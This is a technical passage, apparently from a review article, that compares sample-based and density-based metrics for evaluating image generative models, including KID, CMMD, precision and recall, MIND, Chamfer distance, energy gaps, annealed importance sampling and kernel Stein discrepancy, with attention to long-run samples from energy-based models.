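Other formulas can compare the same Inception, CLIP or DINOv2 features that the Fréchet distance uses. Most need fewer images than FID, and some estimate the share of samples that resemble real data, which is close to what a long-run test is meant to measure. Like FID, they evaluate only the samples, so they fail as tests of the density model if the chains never mix.

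### Kernel distances: KID and CMMD

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski and colleagues proposed, starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are. Theirs is

$$k(x,y) = \left(\frac{x^\top y}{d} + 1\right)^3,$$

where $d$ is the number of features. KID compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets. For $m$ real images $x$ and $n$ generated images $y$,

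$$\mathrm{KID} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages have the same expected value, so KID is zero on average. The first two averages leave out each image's similarity to itself, because including it would make a small set look more tightly grouped than it is. Every remaining pair consists of two independent images, so the estimate is right on average at any sample size, which makes KID suitable for small samples. The estimate can be slightly negative. Its running time grows with the square of the number of images, so Bińkowski and colleagues average it over 100 random subsets of 1,000.

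The cubic kernel makes KID compare skew as well as means and covariances. With a single feature, the kernel expands to $1 + 3xy + 3x^2y^2 + x^3y^3$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KID} = 3(\Delta m_1)^2 + 3(\Delta m_2)^2 + (\Delta m_3)^2,$$

where $\Delta m_j$ is the difference between the two sets in the average of the feature's $j$th power. Take the earlier example in which 10% of the samples sit 5 units away from the data. KID is about 216. A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance as those samples has a KID of about 45, although the Fréchet distance is 0.89 for both.

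KID still misses differences that appear only in moments above the third. A feature that is −1 or +1 with equal probability has a KID of 0 against a standard normal. Chen found the same weakness with real Inception features, where the two-humped fake features described earlier had a KID of −0.0003, compared with 0.0001 for held-out real ones. KID can also miss a loss of variety when samples are scarce. With 100 features and 100 samples, it detected a 5% to 25% shrinkage less than a quarter of the time.

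Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, replaced both the features and the kernel. Their measure, CMMD, uses CLIP features and the Gaussian kernel

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 10,$$

in the same formula, and multiplies the result by 1,000. With this kernel, the true distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In a test on two-dimensional data, they moved the four parts of a Gaussian mixture apart while holding the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance from the original stayed at 0 while the kernel distance rose steadily.

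Their main experiments used Muse, a text-to-image model that represents a picture as a grid of codes, which a decoder turns into pixels. When they replaced each code with a random one 20% of the time, the pictures got visibly worse. FID against COCO photographs nevertheless improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. They also distorted the COCO photographs themselves and compared them with the clean originals. FID again improved over the first few levels of distortion, so the result isn't specific to Muse's output.

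In a further test, raters preferred pictures from the full Muse model to those from a version that stopped early for 92.5% of 1,633 prompts. CMMD also favoured the full model, but FID and KID favoured the early-stopped version. CMMD was nearly constant between 5,000 and 30,000 images, whereas FID needed more than 20,000 to stabilise.

CMMD's weak point is the choice of kernel width $\sigma$. Jayasumana and colleagues report that it had little effect on the overall trends, but Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, object that in high dimensions a badly chosen width can greatly increase the number of samples needed to detect a difference. Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, cite work on CLIP features in which the kernel distance was competitive only at suitable widths.

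A short calculation supports the objection. Suppose the CLIP features have length 1, a common scaling. Two of them can then never be more than 2 apart, so with $\sigma = 10$ the kernel always lies between 0.98 and 1. Over that range it is almost a straight line in the squared distance, and the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CMMD} \approx 1000\,\frac{\|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

At that scale, CMMD would compare little more than the means, leaving out the covariances that FID includes. A width closer to the typical distance between features would avoid this.

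Both kernel distances also respond weakly to small amounts of misplaced mass. If a share $f$ of the samples is junk and the rest match the data, the gap between the samples and the data is $f$ times the gap between the junk and the data. Both distances square this gap, so they are proportional to $f^2$. A model with 1% junk scores one ten-thousandth as much as a model that produces only that junk.

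Some papers report CMMD alongside FID, such as *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), which is about faster diffusion sampling. According to *M3-Score* (2026), FID is still the most frequently reported measure in medical imaging, and a drawback of CLIP there is that it was trained mostly on natural images.

### Precision and recall

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) separately measures precision, the share of generated images that look realistic, and recall, the share of real images that the model could have produced.

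To estimate them, a program draws a ball around each real image's feature vector that reaches its $k$th nearest neighbour among the other real images. Together, the balls approximate the region that real images occupy. Precision is the fraction of generated images that fall inside at least one ball:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\,y_j \text{ lies in the ball of some real image}\,\big].$$

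Recall is the fraction of real images that fall inside at least one of the balls around the generated images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used $k = 3$, 50,000 images from each set and features from VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier.

Precision is easy to interpret in a long-run test. If 10% of the samples are misplaced, ideal precision is 0.9, and if 1% are misplaced, it is 0.99. The shortfall is proportional to the share of misplaced samples, whereas the Fréchet distance in the one-feature example fell from 0.89 to 0.016 for the same change. Precision also separates two failures that the Fréchet distance rated equally in that example. It drops when some samples are misplaced but stays high when every sample shifts slightly, because most of them remain among the real images.

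In one of the 2019 experiments, two versions of the face generator StyleGAN had almost the same FID, but one made good faces with limited variety, while nearly all the faces from the other were low quality. The second version had much lower precision.

Estimated precision is well below the ideal, however. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, drew both sets from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian and got a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67. A baseline can correct for this. Let $p_0$ be the precision of held-out real photographs, and suppose that a share $f$ of the model's samples falls outside every ball while the rest follow the data. Then

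$$\text{precision} = (1-f)\,p_0, \qquad f = 1 - \frac{\text{precision}}{p_0}.$$

With $p_0 = 0.68$ and 10% junk, precision is 0.61. The estimate of the junk fraction $f$ has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points with 5,000 samples, 5,000 held-out photographs and a fixed reference set, so it can detect 10% junk but not 1%.

Outliers cause a worse problem. An unusual real image is far from its neighbours, so its ball is very large, and any sample inside that ball counts as realistic. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes an extreme case, a "model" that produces only the two training images that are farthest apart. Both are real, so precision is 1. Each image's ball reaches the other image and therefore contains the whole training set, so recall is also 1.

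Precision and recall also ignore proportions. If the data are 90% cats and 10% dogs and the model makes cats and dogs equally often, every sample is realistic and every real image has similar ones among the samples, so both scores are close to those of a perfect model. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, tested this with real ImageNet photographs. They took 100 of the 1,000 categories and raised their share of the images from 10% to 90%. Recall should have fallen but rose from 0.711 to 0.740, and precision hardly moved. FID rose from 0.76 to 26.64. Proportions matter for a density model, so precision and recall can supplement FID but not replace it.

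### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues proposed two related scores that are less sensitive to outliers. *Density* (not to be confused with probability density) counts how many real images' balls contain each generated image, instead of whether any do:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,y_j \text{ lies in the ball of } x_i\,\big].$$

A generated image near a lone outlier is in only one ball, so it adds little to the score. *Coverage* is the fraction of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image. It uses balls around real images only, so unrealistic samples cannot create large balls, as they can with recall.

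For both scores, Naeem and colleagues calculated what a perfect model would get. Its average density is exactly 1. Its average coverage is

$$1 - \frac{(N-1)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)\cdots(M+N-k)},$$

which approaches $1 - 1/2^k$ when the two sets are equally large. Neither value depends on the kind of data or the number of features. The recommended settings, $k=5$ and 10,000 images in each set, give an expected coverage of 0.969, and 5,000 in each give almost the same. If 10% of the samples fall outside every ball and the rest follow the data, density averages 0.9 without any correction.

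A model that generates the right kinds of image in the wrong proportions still has an average density of 1, but its coverage is lower. For example, a model might generate half cats and half dogs when 90% of the real images are cats. If the two kinds of image are well separated, its coverage with 5,000 images in each set and $k=5$ would be about 0.90, against 0.97 for a perfect model. The real cats have fewer generated cats near them than they would with a perfect model, so more of their balls contain no generated image.

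Vashist and colleagues varied $k$ for a generator called iMF-XL/2, which makes an ImageNet picture in one step. They used Inception features and 10,000 images in each set:

| $k$ | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

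Precision and recall mean little unless the value of $k$ is stated. The coverage figures match the expected score of a perfect model at every $k$, so coverage on these features could not distinguish the generator's output from real photographs.

Density has problems with both small and large samples. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports a large bias and spread for identical Gaussians at 10,000 samples or fewer. Since the average for identical distributions is exactly 1, most of the apparent bias probably comes from the spread. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows. Outliers in the real data can still inflate density, and *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) limits the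 radii of the balls to reduce this effect.

The 2023 paper also includes an example relevant to long chains. As the researchers widened a narrow fake distribution towards the width of the real one, coverage stayed at 1, but it dropped to 0 when the fake distribution became wider than the real one. This happens because two points from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, while a sample from a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ is about $\sqrt{d(1+s^2)}$ from a real point. The second distance is smaller when $s$ is below 1, so with enough dimensions the sample falls inside almost every ball, whereas it falls inside none when $s$ is above 1.

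Long-run samples that have lost variety could therefore get excellent precision, density and coverage. But recall detects this failure. The samples are closer to each other than to the real images, so their balls don't reach those images.

### Sliced distances and token counts

Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, avoid both the Gaussian fit and the balls. The Monge Inception Distance (MIND), which they developed at Google DeepMind, uses the fact that the Wasserstein-2 distance is easy to compute for one feature: sort both sets, pair the values in order and average the squared differences. For many features, MIND projects every feature vector onto a random direction $u$, computes this distance, and averages over $M$ directions:

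$$\mathrm{MIND} = \frac{3d}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}W_2^2\big(u_i^\top X,\ u_i^\top Y\big).$$

The factor $3d$ puts the scores on roughly the same scale as FID. The group found that 100 to 1,000 directions were enough.

With a single feature, this approach penalizes small amounts of junk more heavily than the Fréchet distance does. When 10% of the samples are 5 units away, the true squared Wasserstein distance is about 1.2. With 1% that far away, it is about 0.065, four times the Fréchet distance.

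Averaging over random directions loses some of that advantage. Each projection is a weighted sum of the features, and a sum of many independent features is close to Gaussian even if the individual features are not. If all 2,048 features were independent and equal to −1 or +1 with equal probability, MIND's score against a standard normal would be below 0.01 before sampling error, although the true squared distance is over 800. Real Inception features are correlated and their random projections are not Gaussian, so this weakness should be milder in practice.

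Berthet and colleagues mixed 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% celebrity faces into ImageNet pictures and counted how often each measure ranked the five mixtures correctly by contamination. With 5,000 or more images, MIND did as well as a Gaussian-kernel distance, and FID did worse. Of the experiments in these papers, this is the closest to a long-run test, though faces are easier to spot than slightly wrong pictures of the right kind. MIND also separated a diffusion model's output from real images with 5,000 samples, while FID needed more than 10,000.

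In a test of whether the measures can be fooled, adjusting 4,096 copies of one picture until their features matched the mean and covariance of the data reduced FID to 11.2% of its original value, the kernel distance to 12.2% and MIND to 31.1%. MIND is therefore harder to fool than the other two, but it can still be fooled.

Gallegati and colleagues apply the same sliced distance to CLIP and DINOv2 features. They prove that the number of random directions needed for a given accuracy has a bound that grows with the number of dimensions in which the features vary, not with the length of the feature vector. They tested their measure, APEX, on ordinary scenes, faces, skin lesions, chest X-rays, satellite pictures and AI-generated images, and report stable scores across these datasets. The tests included colour shifts, so APEX might suit oversaturated chains, though its DINOv2 features come from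 a network trained to tolerate such shifts.

Jia and colleagues replace the features altogether. A network turns each 256 by 256 image into 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. Their Codebook Histogram Distance compares how often each token appears in the two sets:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left\|\sqrt{h_r} - \sqrt{h_g}\right\|,$$

where $h_r$ and $h_g$ are the lists of token frequencies. They average this with a similar distance for pairs of neighbouring tokens. If 10% of a model's tokens never occurred in real images and the other 90% had the right frequencies, the first distance would be 0.23, and with 1% it would be 0.07, a much smaller drop than FID's. But junk images probably share most of their tokens with real ones, which would weaken the response. Jia and colleagues report better agreement with human ratings than earlier measures, but they did not test whether their distance detects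 the wrong mix of images.

### Chamfer distance

Vashist and colleagues return to nearest neighbours but don't draw balls around the points. They built two small sets of points, one the corners of a pentagon and the other the corners of a larger, rotated pentagon plus its centre. The sets share no points, yet precision, recall and coverage with $k=1$ are all perfect, density is 2.5 and the Fréchet distance is 0.

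Their replacement measures distances between the sets directly. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from a generated image to its $K$ nearest real images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big\|f(y_i) - f(x^{(j)}_i)\big\|,$$

where $f$ is the feature extractor and $x^{(j)}_i$ is the $j$th nearest real image to $y_i$. Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from a real image to its nearest generated ones. Lower is better for both.

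In one test, researchers added increasing noise to compressed versions of 5,000 photographs. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 while Chamfer-Fidelity rose from 31.4 to 35.0. This test is unusually hard on precision and recall, because each damaged picture was a copy of a reference image and stayed close to it. The same could happen in a long-run test whose chains start from the reference photographs, so the starting and reference photographs should not overlap.

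The paper compares about 30 ImageNet results from GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models. StyleGAN-XL and the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 have similar FIDs (2.09 and 1.92), but DiT-XL/2 is much better on Chamfer-Fidelity (58.0 against 76.2).

Chamfer-Coverage responds only weakly to wrong category proportions, rising from 10.09 to 11.14 when the 100 favoured categories went from 10% to 90% of the images. Sample size affects it almost as much. When real photographs replaced the model samples, it fell from 10.57 with 10,000 images to 9.56 with 50,000. Vashist and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a larger set does cover the data better. But when comparing two models, it causes the same problem as FID's finite-sample bias, so the sample sizes must be equal.

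Chamfer-Fidelity is most useful for finding individual bad images. In a plot of the distances, very bad images form a separate group, whereas a slight flaw in every image shifts the whole distribution. Someone checking 5,000 long-run samples could sort them by distance and look at the worst few hundred. If the samples are closer to the training images than held-out photographs are, the model is probably copying them.

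### A test with a p-value

Unlike the measures so far, Chen's ZID indicates whether a score could have arisen by chance. It scores the similarity of two images in three ways. For each one, it computes the total similarity $U_x$ among the real images and $U_y$ among the generated ones, then takes a weighted sum and a difference of the two. The weighted sum works like the kernel distance. The difference $U_x - U_y$ is negative when the generated images are more alike than the real ones, so it shows whether the samples have too little variety or too much.

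The program standardises these six numbers and combines them into one score, which a single large value can raise on its own. It then shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times and recomputes the score each time. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the original, whose score is at least as high as the original's.

ZID was 17.2 on the noise images that had misleadingly good FID scores, and none of 499 shuffles gave a value as high. On held-out photographs, ZID was 0.86, with a p-value of 0.33. It also correctly indicated too little variety in samples from two diffusion models at strong guidance.

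A p-value has limited use for current long-run samples, because scores as high as Hill and colleagues' leave little doubt that the samples differ from the data. The direction of the difference would be more informative, for example in deciding whether the CelebA chains lost variety as they got longer. Shuffling also assumes that the images are independent, so if a researcher keeps several images from each chain, the shuffle has to move them together.

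### Using them on 5,000 long-run samples

All of these measures can run on 5,000 images, though the papers that introduced some of them used more. The table gives the sample sizes in those papers and the score that a perfect model would get, on average, with 5,000 samples and 5,000 reference images:

| Measure | Images in the original tests | Perfect model at 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| KID | 25,000, in subsets of 1,000 | 0 |
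| CMMD | 5,000 to 30,000 | 0 |
| Precision and recall | 50,000 | Needs a baseline of real images |
| Density ($k=5$) | 10,000 | 1 |
| Coverage ($k=5$) | 10,000 | 0.97 |
| MIND | 5,000 recommended | Above 0 |
| Chamfer distance | 5,000 to 100,000 | Needs a baseline of real images |
| ZID | 512 to 25,000 | Shuffling gives the comparison |

Nobody appears to have published any of these scores for long-run samples from an energy-based model. The papers above tested GANs, diffusion models and other image generators, and Hill and colleagues report only FID for their long chains. The 2026 measures have also had little time to be adopted. Chen mentions MIND as related work, and the Chamfer paper dates from November 2026.

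Adding these measures would take almost no computation compared with running the chains, and the Inception features of 5,000 final images fit in about 40 megabytes. A researcher could use those features to estimate the share of junk with density or corrected precision, and to check the proportions with FID or KID. Releasing the images as well would let others repeat the comparison with CLIP or DINOv2 features without running the chains again.

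## Which tests use the model's density directly?

An energy-based model assigns an energy to any image, including real photographs, so researchers can test the energy function as well as the images that a chain produces. These tests can catch errors that FID misses. But most of them check the energy only near real images or near the samples being tested, and tests based on the energy's gradient are barely sensitive to wrong proportions between modes.

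### The energy gap

The simplest test compares two average energies. Nijkamp and colleagues define the energy gap as

$$d = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[U(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{samples}}[U(x)].$$

The gap doesn't depend on $Z$, and it is zero if the model's density matches the data and the samples really come from the model, because both averages are then over the same distribution. A large gap in either direction means that the learning or the sampling has failed, but it doesn't show which.

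The gap in average energy between the data and model samples can be very sensitive to small differences between them. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. Its energy is half the squared distance from the origin, which has a mean of 1,536 and a standard deviation of about 39 over model samples. If the data are 1% wider in every direction, their average energy is 1,567. With 5,000 images in each set, the gap of 31 is about 40 times its standard error.

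However, training can close the gap without convergence. The weight updates alternately steepen and flatten the energy, which keeps the gap near zero. Nijkamp and colleagues found that the gap and the average gradient rise together, then reverse within about three updates. A gap near zero on a training curve is therefore not evidence about the steady state.

The gap is more informative when it is computed with samples from fresh long chains instead of the training samples. On non-convergent models, such chains reach oversaturated images with much lower energy than the data, so the gap is large and positive.

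Even with exact samples, a zero gap is weak evidence that a model fits the data. Multiplying the energy $U$ by a number $\beta$ changes the average negative log-likelihood to $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[U] + \log Z(\beta)$, whose derivative with respect to $\beta$ is the energy gap. The gap is therefore zero at the $\beta$ with the best likelihood, whatever else is wrong with $U$. In the Gaussian example, a dataset made of copies of a single point 55.4 units from the origin would have zero gap. Comparing full histograms of the energies would reveal the copies, but not a wrong mix of cats and dogs if their pictures have similar energies.

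### Annealed importance sampling

To turn energies into likelihoods, a researcher needs $Z$. One way is to start from a distribution with a known constant, such as Gaussian noise, and estimate the ratio of the two constants:

$$\frac{Z_1}{Z_0} = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[\exp(U_0(x) - U_1(x))\big].$$

The average uses samples from the known distribution $p_0$, so it needs no samples from the model. It works only if the two distributions overlap well. If $p_0$ is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the model is a Gaussian half as wide, a reliable average would take about $10^{551}$ samples, because almost all of the total comes from points that $p_0$ practically never produces.

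Annealed importance sampling, which Radford Neal introduced in 2001, replaces the single jump with a ladder of intermediate distributions. At each rung, a few MCMC steps move the samples to the new distribution, and the program estimates the ratio between neighbouring constants. The logarithms of the ratios add up to the logarithm of the whole:

$$\log Z_{\text{model}} = \log Z_{\text{noise}} + \sum_t \log \frac{Z_t}{Z_{t+1}}.$$

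With 1,000 equal rungs between the two Gaussians, the relative variance of the weights at each rung is only 0.003.

Gao and colleagues used the 1,000 noise levels already in their recovery-likelihood model as a ladder. They generated samples at each level, computed each sample's energy under that level and the next cleaner one, and averaged the exponentials of the differences. This gave the 3.18 bits per dimension mentioned earlier.

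The error has a known direction. If $A$ is the estimated ratio at one rung and $\mu$ is the true ratio, $A$ is right on average, but its logarithm is too low:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log A] \approx \log\mu - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{2\mu^2}.$$

This is why the model's likelihood is overestimated. The error shrinks as the number of samples grows. Gao and colleagues' estimates rose from below and levelled off, as the formula predicts.

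With a fine ladder this error is small. In the Gaussian example, even one sample per rung would bias the total by only 1.5 nats, or 0.0007 bits per dimension. Regions that the samples never visit can cause a larger error, because their mass is missing from every average. This error also makes the likelihood look too good, and more samples of the same kind do not reduce it. Gao and colleagues' samples came from the tethered chains described earlier, which would hardly reach an oversaturated basin. If such a basin held $e^{1000}$ times as much mass as the realistic images, the reported likelihood would be too good by 0.47 bits per dimension, and the curves would still level off.

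An energy-based model provides no exact samples, so the ladder cannot be run backwards from them to noise. A backward run would give an error in the other direction, so the answer would lie between the two results.

Later groups have had trouble with the method on images. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) reports that it was "highly unstable" for one family of models trained on handwritten digits, and that its estimates of $\log Z$ changed considerably with the sampler's step size. Yu and colleagues left the method out of their image results because its variance on images was too high in preliminary experiments.

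### Energies that come normalised

Recent methods try to learn energies whose constant is already known, so that no ladder is needed at test time. In dual score matching, the method of Guth and colleagues that the first section mentioned, the network computes an energy $U(y,t)$ for an image $y$ that contains Gaussian noise of variance $t$. Training fits both of its derivatives to targets that depend on the clean image $x$:

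$$\nabla_y U \;\to\; \frac{y-x}{t}, \qquad \partial_t U \;\to\; \frac{d}{2t} - \frac{\|y-x\|^2}{2t^2}.$$

The first is the standard denoising target of diffusion models. The second describes how the energy of a fixed image changes as the noise level rises. Together they link the energies of separate modes through the noise levels at which the modes merge, and the almost Gaussian distribution at the highest noise level fixes the normalizing constant.

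The trained network computed the energies of 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while the corresponding diffusion model would have needed more than three hours. However, the network took about 120 hours to train, compared with 32 for the diffusion model. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) extends the method to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others and normalises the energy in the same way.

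On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, Guth and colleagues' model scored 3.36 bits per dimension. Yu and colleagues' network, which learns to classify pairs of images at different noise levels, reached 2.94, a difference of about 3,600 nats per image. Guth and colleagues warn that the method of shrinking the images, the treatment of whole-number pixel values and the type of estimate can shift such scores by half a bit or more. Yu and colleagues made the same choices on all three, so this comparison is fairer than most, though both scores are estimates rather than bounds.

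Guth and colleagues also tested whether the energies of individual images are reliable. They split the training data in half and trained a separate model on each half. With 100,000 images per model, the two models assigned nearly the same log-probability to every image, so these values depend little on which images were in the training set. They note that the two models could still share a bias, which only a known true density would reveal.

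The two training targets may share a bias, because both use real images with added noise and neither affects the energy in regions that such images never reach. If the network put a deep basin there, $\exp(-U)$ would integrate to far more than one, but the constant computed at the highest noise level would not change. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee of a good energy. A long Markov chain started from real images could find such a basin if no high barrier blocked the way, so long-run samples remain useful for testing a model that is supposedly normalised.

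### Kernel Stein discrepancy

Another test needs only the score, $s(x) = \nabla\log p(x) = -\nabla U(x)$, so $Z$ drops out as it does in Langevin dynamics. The test rests on an identity that holds for every smooth vector function $g$ that does not grow too fast:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[s(x)\cdot g(x) + \nabla\cdot g(x)\big] = 0.$$

For a standard Gaussian in one dimension, $s(x) = -x$. Taking $g(x) = x$ gives $\mathbb{E}[1 - x^2] = 0$, which is true because the variance is 1. If the data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.1, the same average is −0.21, so the data do not come from that Gaussian.

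Jackson Gorham and Lester Mackey proposed discrepancies of this type in 2015 to judge the output of MCMC samplers. The kernel version finds the function $g$, from a large family defined by a kernel $k$, that violates the identity most. The answer has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KSD}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'\sim q}\Big[s(x)^\top s(x')\,k + s(x)^\top\nabla_{x'}k + s(x')^\top\nabla_x k + \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 k}{\partial x_i\,\partial x'_i}\Big].$$

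Here $k$ is short for $k(x,x')$, and $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the distribution $q$ under test. If $q$ is the set of real images, the discrepancy tests whether the energy fits the data, and no Markov chain is needed. With long-run samples as $q$, it tests whether the sampler sampled from the distribution the energy defines. FID cannot separate errors in the energy from errors in the sampler. The choice of kernel also matters, because with the common Gaussian kernel the discrepancy can shrink to zero for samples that do not approach the target.

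The main weakness is wrong proportions between separated modes. For a mixture of two components, *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) writes the score as

$$s(x) = w_0(x)\,s_0(x) + w_1(x)\,s_1(x),$$

where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the scores of the components, and $w_0(x)$ and $w_1(x)$ are the probabilities that a point at $x$ came from each of them. If the components lie far apart, the weights are almost exactly 0 and 1 wherever there is data, whether a component holds 10% of the mass or 90%.

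A one-dimensional example shows how badly the KSD test can miss wrong mode weights. Suppose the data have 90% of their mass in one mode and 10% in another, 10 units away, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model puts half in each. The Fisher divergence, which is the average squared difference between the two scores over the data, is about 0.000009. Moving both modes by just 0.1 would give 0.01, about a thousand times as much. If a kernel never exceeds 1, as with the Gaussian kernel, $\mathrm{KSD}^2$ cannot exceed the Fisher divergence, so here it is far below the random error, which is on the order of 0.0002 with 5,000 points. With the modes 6 units apart, the divergence is about 0.016, so the test can detect the wrong weights only when the modes nearly touch.

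*Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) credits Li Wenliang and Heishiro Kanagawa with demonstrating this blindness in 2020. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) had already noted that score matching, which trains a model by minimising the Fisher divergence, is "equally happy with any reweighting of the components". The problem also occurs with discrete data. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) used a discrete version of the divergence to fit the proportions of two Poisson distributions, which describe counts. The divergence gave the right proportion when the two distributions overlapped, but was nearly flat when they did not.

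Matching more derivatives does not reliably fix the blindness. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that it persists with second derivatives, and that matching only the derivative with respect to noise level can also be blind. *Correcting Mode Proportion Bias in Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2025) adds a density-dependent weight to the discrepancy so that small modes count for more. The 2018 paper suggests the cruder remedy of clustering the data first, fitting each cluster separately and weighting the fits by the number of points in each cluster.

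Long-run FID also misses these errors when the Langevin chains cannot cross between modes, as shown earlier, so adding a kernel Stein test would not detect them.

On images, the Fisher divergence also gives too much weight to directions in which the data vary little. In a direction where the data have width $\sigma$, a model that gets the width wrong by a small fraction $\delta$ adds about $4\delta^2/\sigma^2$ to the divergence. A 1% error therefore counts 2,500 times as much at a width of 0.02, roughly that of the noise Hill and colleagues presumably added to their training images, as at a width of 1. The test's score then depends mostly on how well the model describes pixel noise, unless the kernel or some preprocessing reduces the influence of those directions.

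### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

It seems natural to expect a model with the right density to assign higher density to images like its training data than to other images. Researchers test this by computing the model's density on held-out images from the training dataset and on images from another dataset. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image from the first set has a higher density than a randomly chosen image from the second.

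The test gives some information about the relative energies of distant regions, which a chain stuck in one mode never does, and it needs no sampling. But it uses only the ranking of the energies. Multiplying every energy by 10 leaves the AUROC unchanged, although it raises the density to the tenth power and concentrates the mass in far fewer images.

More seriously, a perfect model can fail. Suppose the familiar data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the model is exactly right. If the unfamiliar data come from a Gaussian with a 10% smaller standard deviation, their average energy is 1,244 instead of 1,536, so nearly every unfamiliar point has a higher density than the familiar points, and the AUROC is almost 0. Nalisnick and colleagues found this pattern in flows, including a Glow model that assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to its own training photographs.

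Their explanation rests on the typical set, the region where the log-density is close to its average over the model's own samples. The batch test mentioned earlier takes $M$ inputs and checks whether

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(-\log p(x_m)\big) - H\right|$$

is small, where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ for familiar images. In the Gaussian example this works almost perfectly, since the two groups differ by 292 nats while individual points vary by about 39.

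Guth and colleagues found that the probabilities of 50,000 ImageNet test photographs differ by a factor of up to about $10^{14{,}000}$, while 50,000 samples from a Gaussian with as many dimensions would span fewer than 200 powers of ten. A range of log-probabilities wide enough to accept most photographs is therefore wide enough to accept many things that are not photographs. In the same model, a plain grey image scored higher than the example photographs and uniform static scored lower. Changing a picture's brightness had little effect, but raising its contrast lowered its probability. Smooth, low-contrast pictures can score well whatever they show, so this may be part of the reason for the house-number result.

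Averaging the log-density over a batch narrows the range of values the test accepts, but this works only when all the inputs in the batch come from the same source. An unfamiliar batch still passes if its average matches.

It is also unclear which photographs a good model should rank highest. Guth and colleagues' model assigns higher density to sparse images than to densely textured ones. Yu and colleagues describe their most probable images as having sharper contours and higher frequencies, and their least probable as regular geometric patterns with lower frequencies. They call this consistent with earlier work, but the two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Computing both models' log-densities on the same images would show whether the models really disagree.

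Current scores could be much higher. Lee and colleagues' 2026 model, for example, averages 0.717. Even a perfect score would not measure how much probability mass a model puts on images that nobody thought to include in the test.

### Targets with a known density

Researchers can avoid many of these uncertainties by training on data from a distribution they define themselves, so they know the true log-density of every point. In two dimensions they can plot the learned and true densities side by side, as Nijkamp and colleagues did in their toy experiments. The data in those experiments had a standard deviation of 0.15 in its narrowest direction. Training with a step size of 0.125, which suits that width, and a stored bank of samples recovered the density closely. Training with a step size of 0.01 and chains started from noise produced the overly concentrated density described earlier.

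A suitable target can also isolate one kind of failure in high dimensions. Guth and colleagues mixed two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, both centred on the origin but with different widths. The samples form two thin shells. Ordinary score matching learned an accurate gradient on each shell, but because almost no samples lie between the shells, it got the energies wrong even after correction for the overall constant. Dual score matching recovered the right energies.

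Yu and colleagues built a target that looks more like image data. They centred a round Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in 784 dimensions, on each of 100 pictures of handwritten digits, 10 of each digit. They compared ways of training an energy function on samples from this mixture.

Their scores are logarithms of squared errors, which the table converts to a typical error in nats. The last column is the amount by which the average negative log-likelihood exceeds the best possible value, which for this mixture is about −688 nats:

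| What training compares | Typical error in log-density (nats) | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients at every noise level, as in diffusion models | 167 | 153 |
| Nearby images at the same noise level | 96 | 89 |
| The same image at different noise levels | 84 | 81 |
| Images and noise levels together, Yu and colleagues' method | 8 | 7 |
| Images and noise levels together, dual score matching | 5 | 4 |

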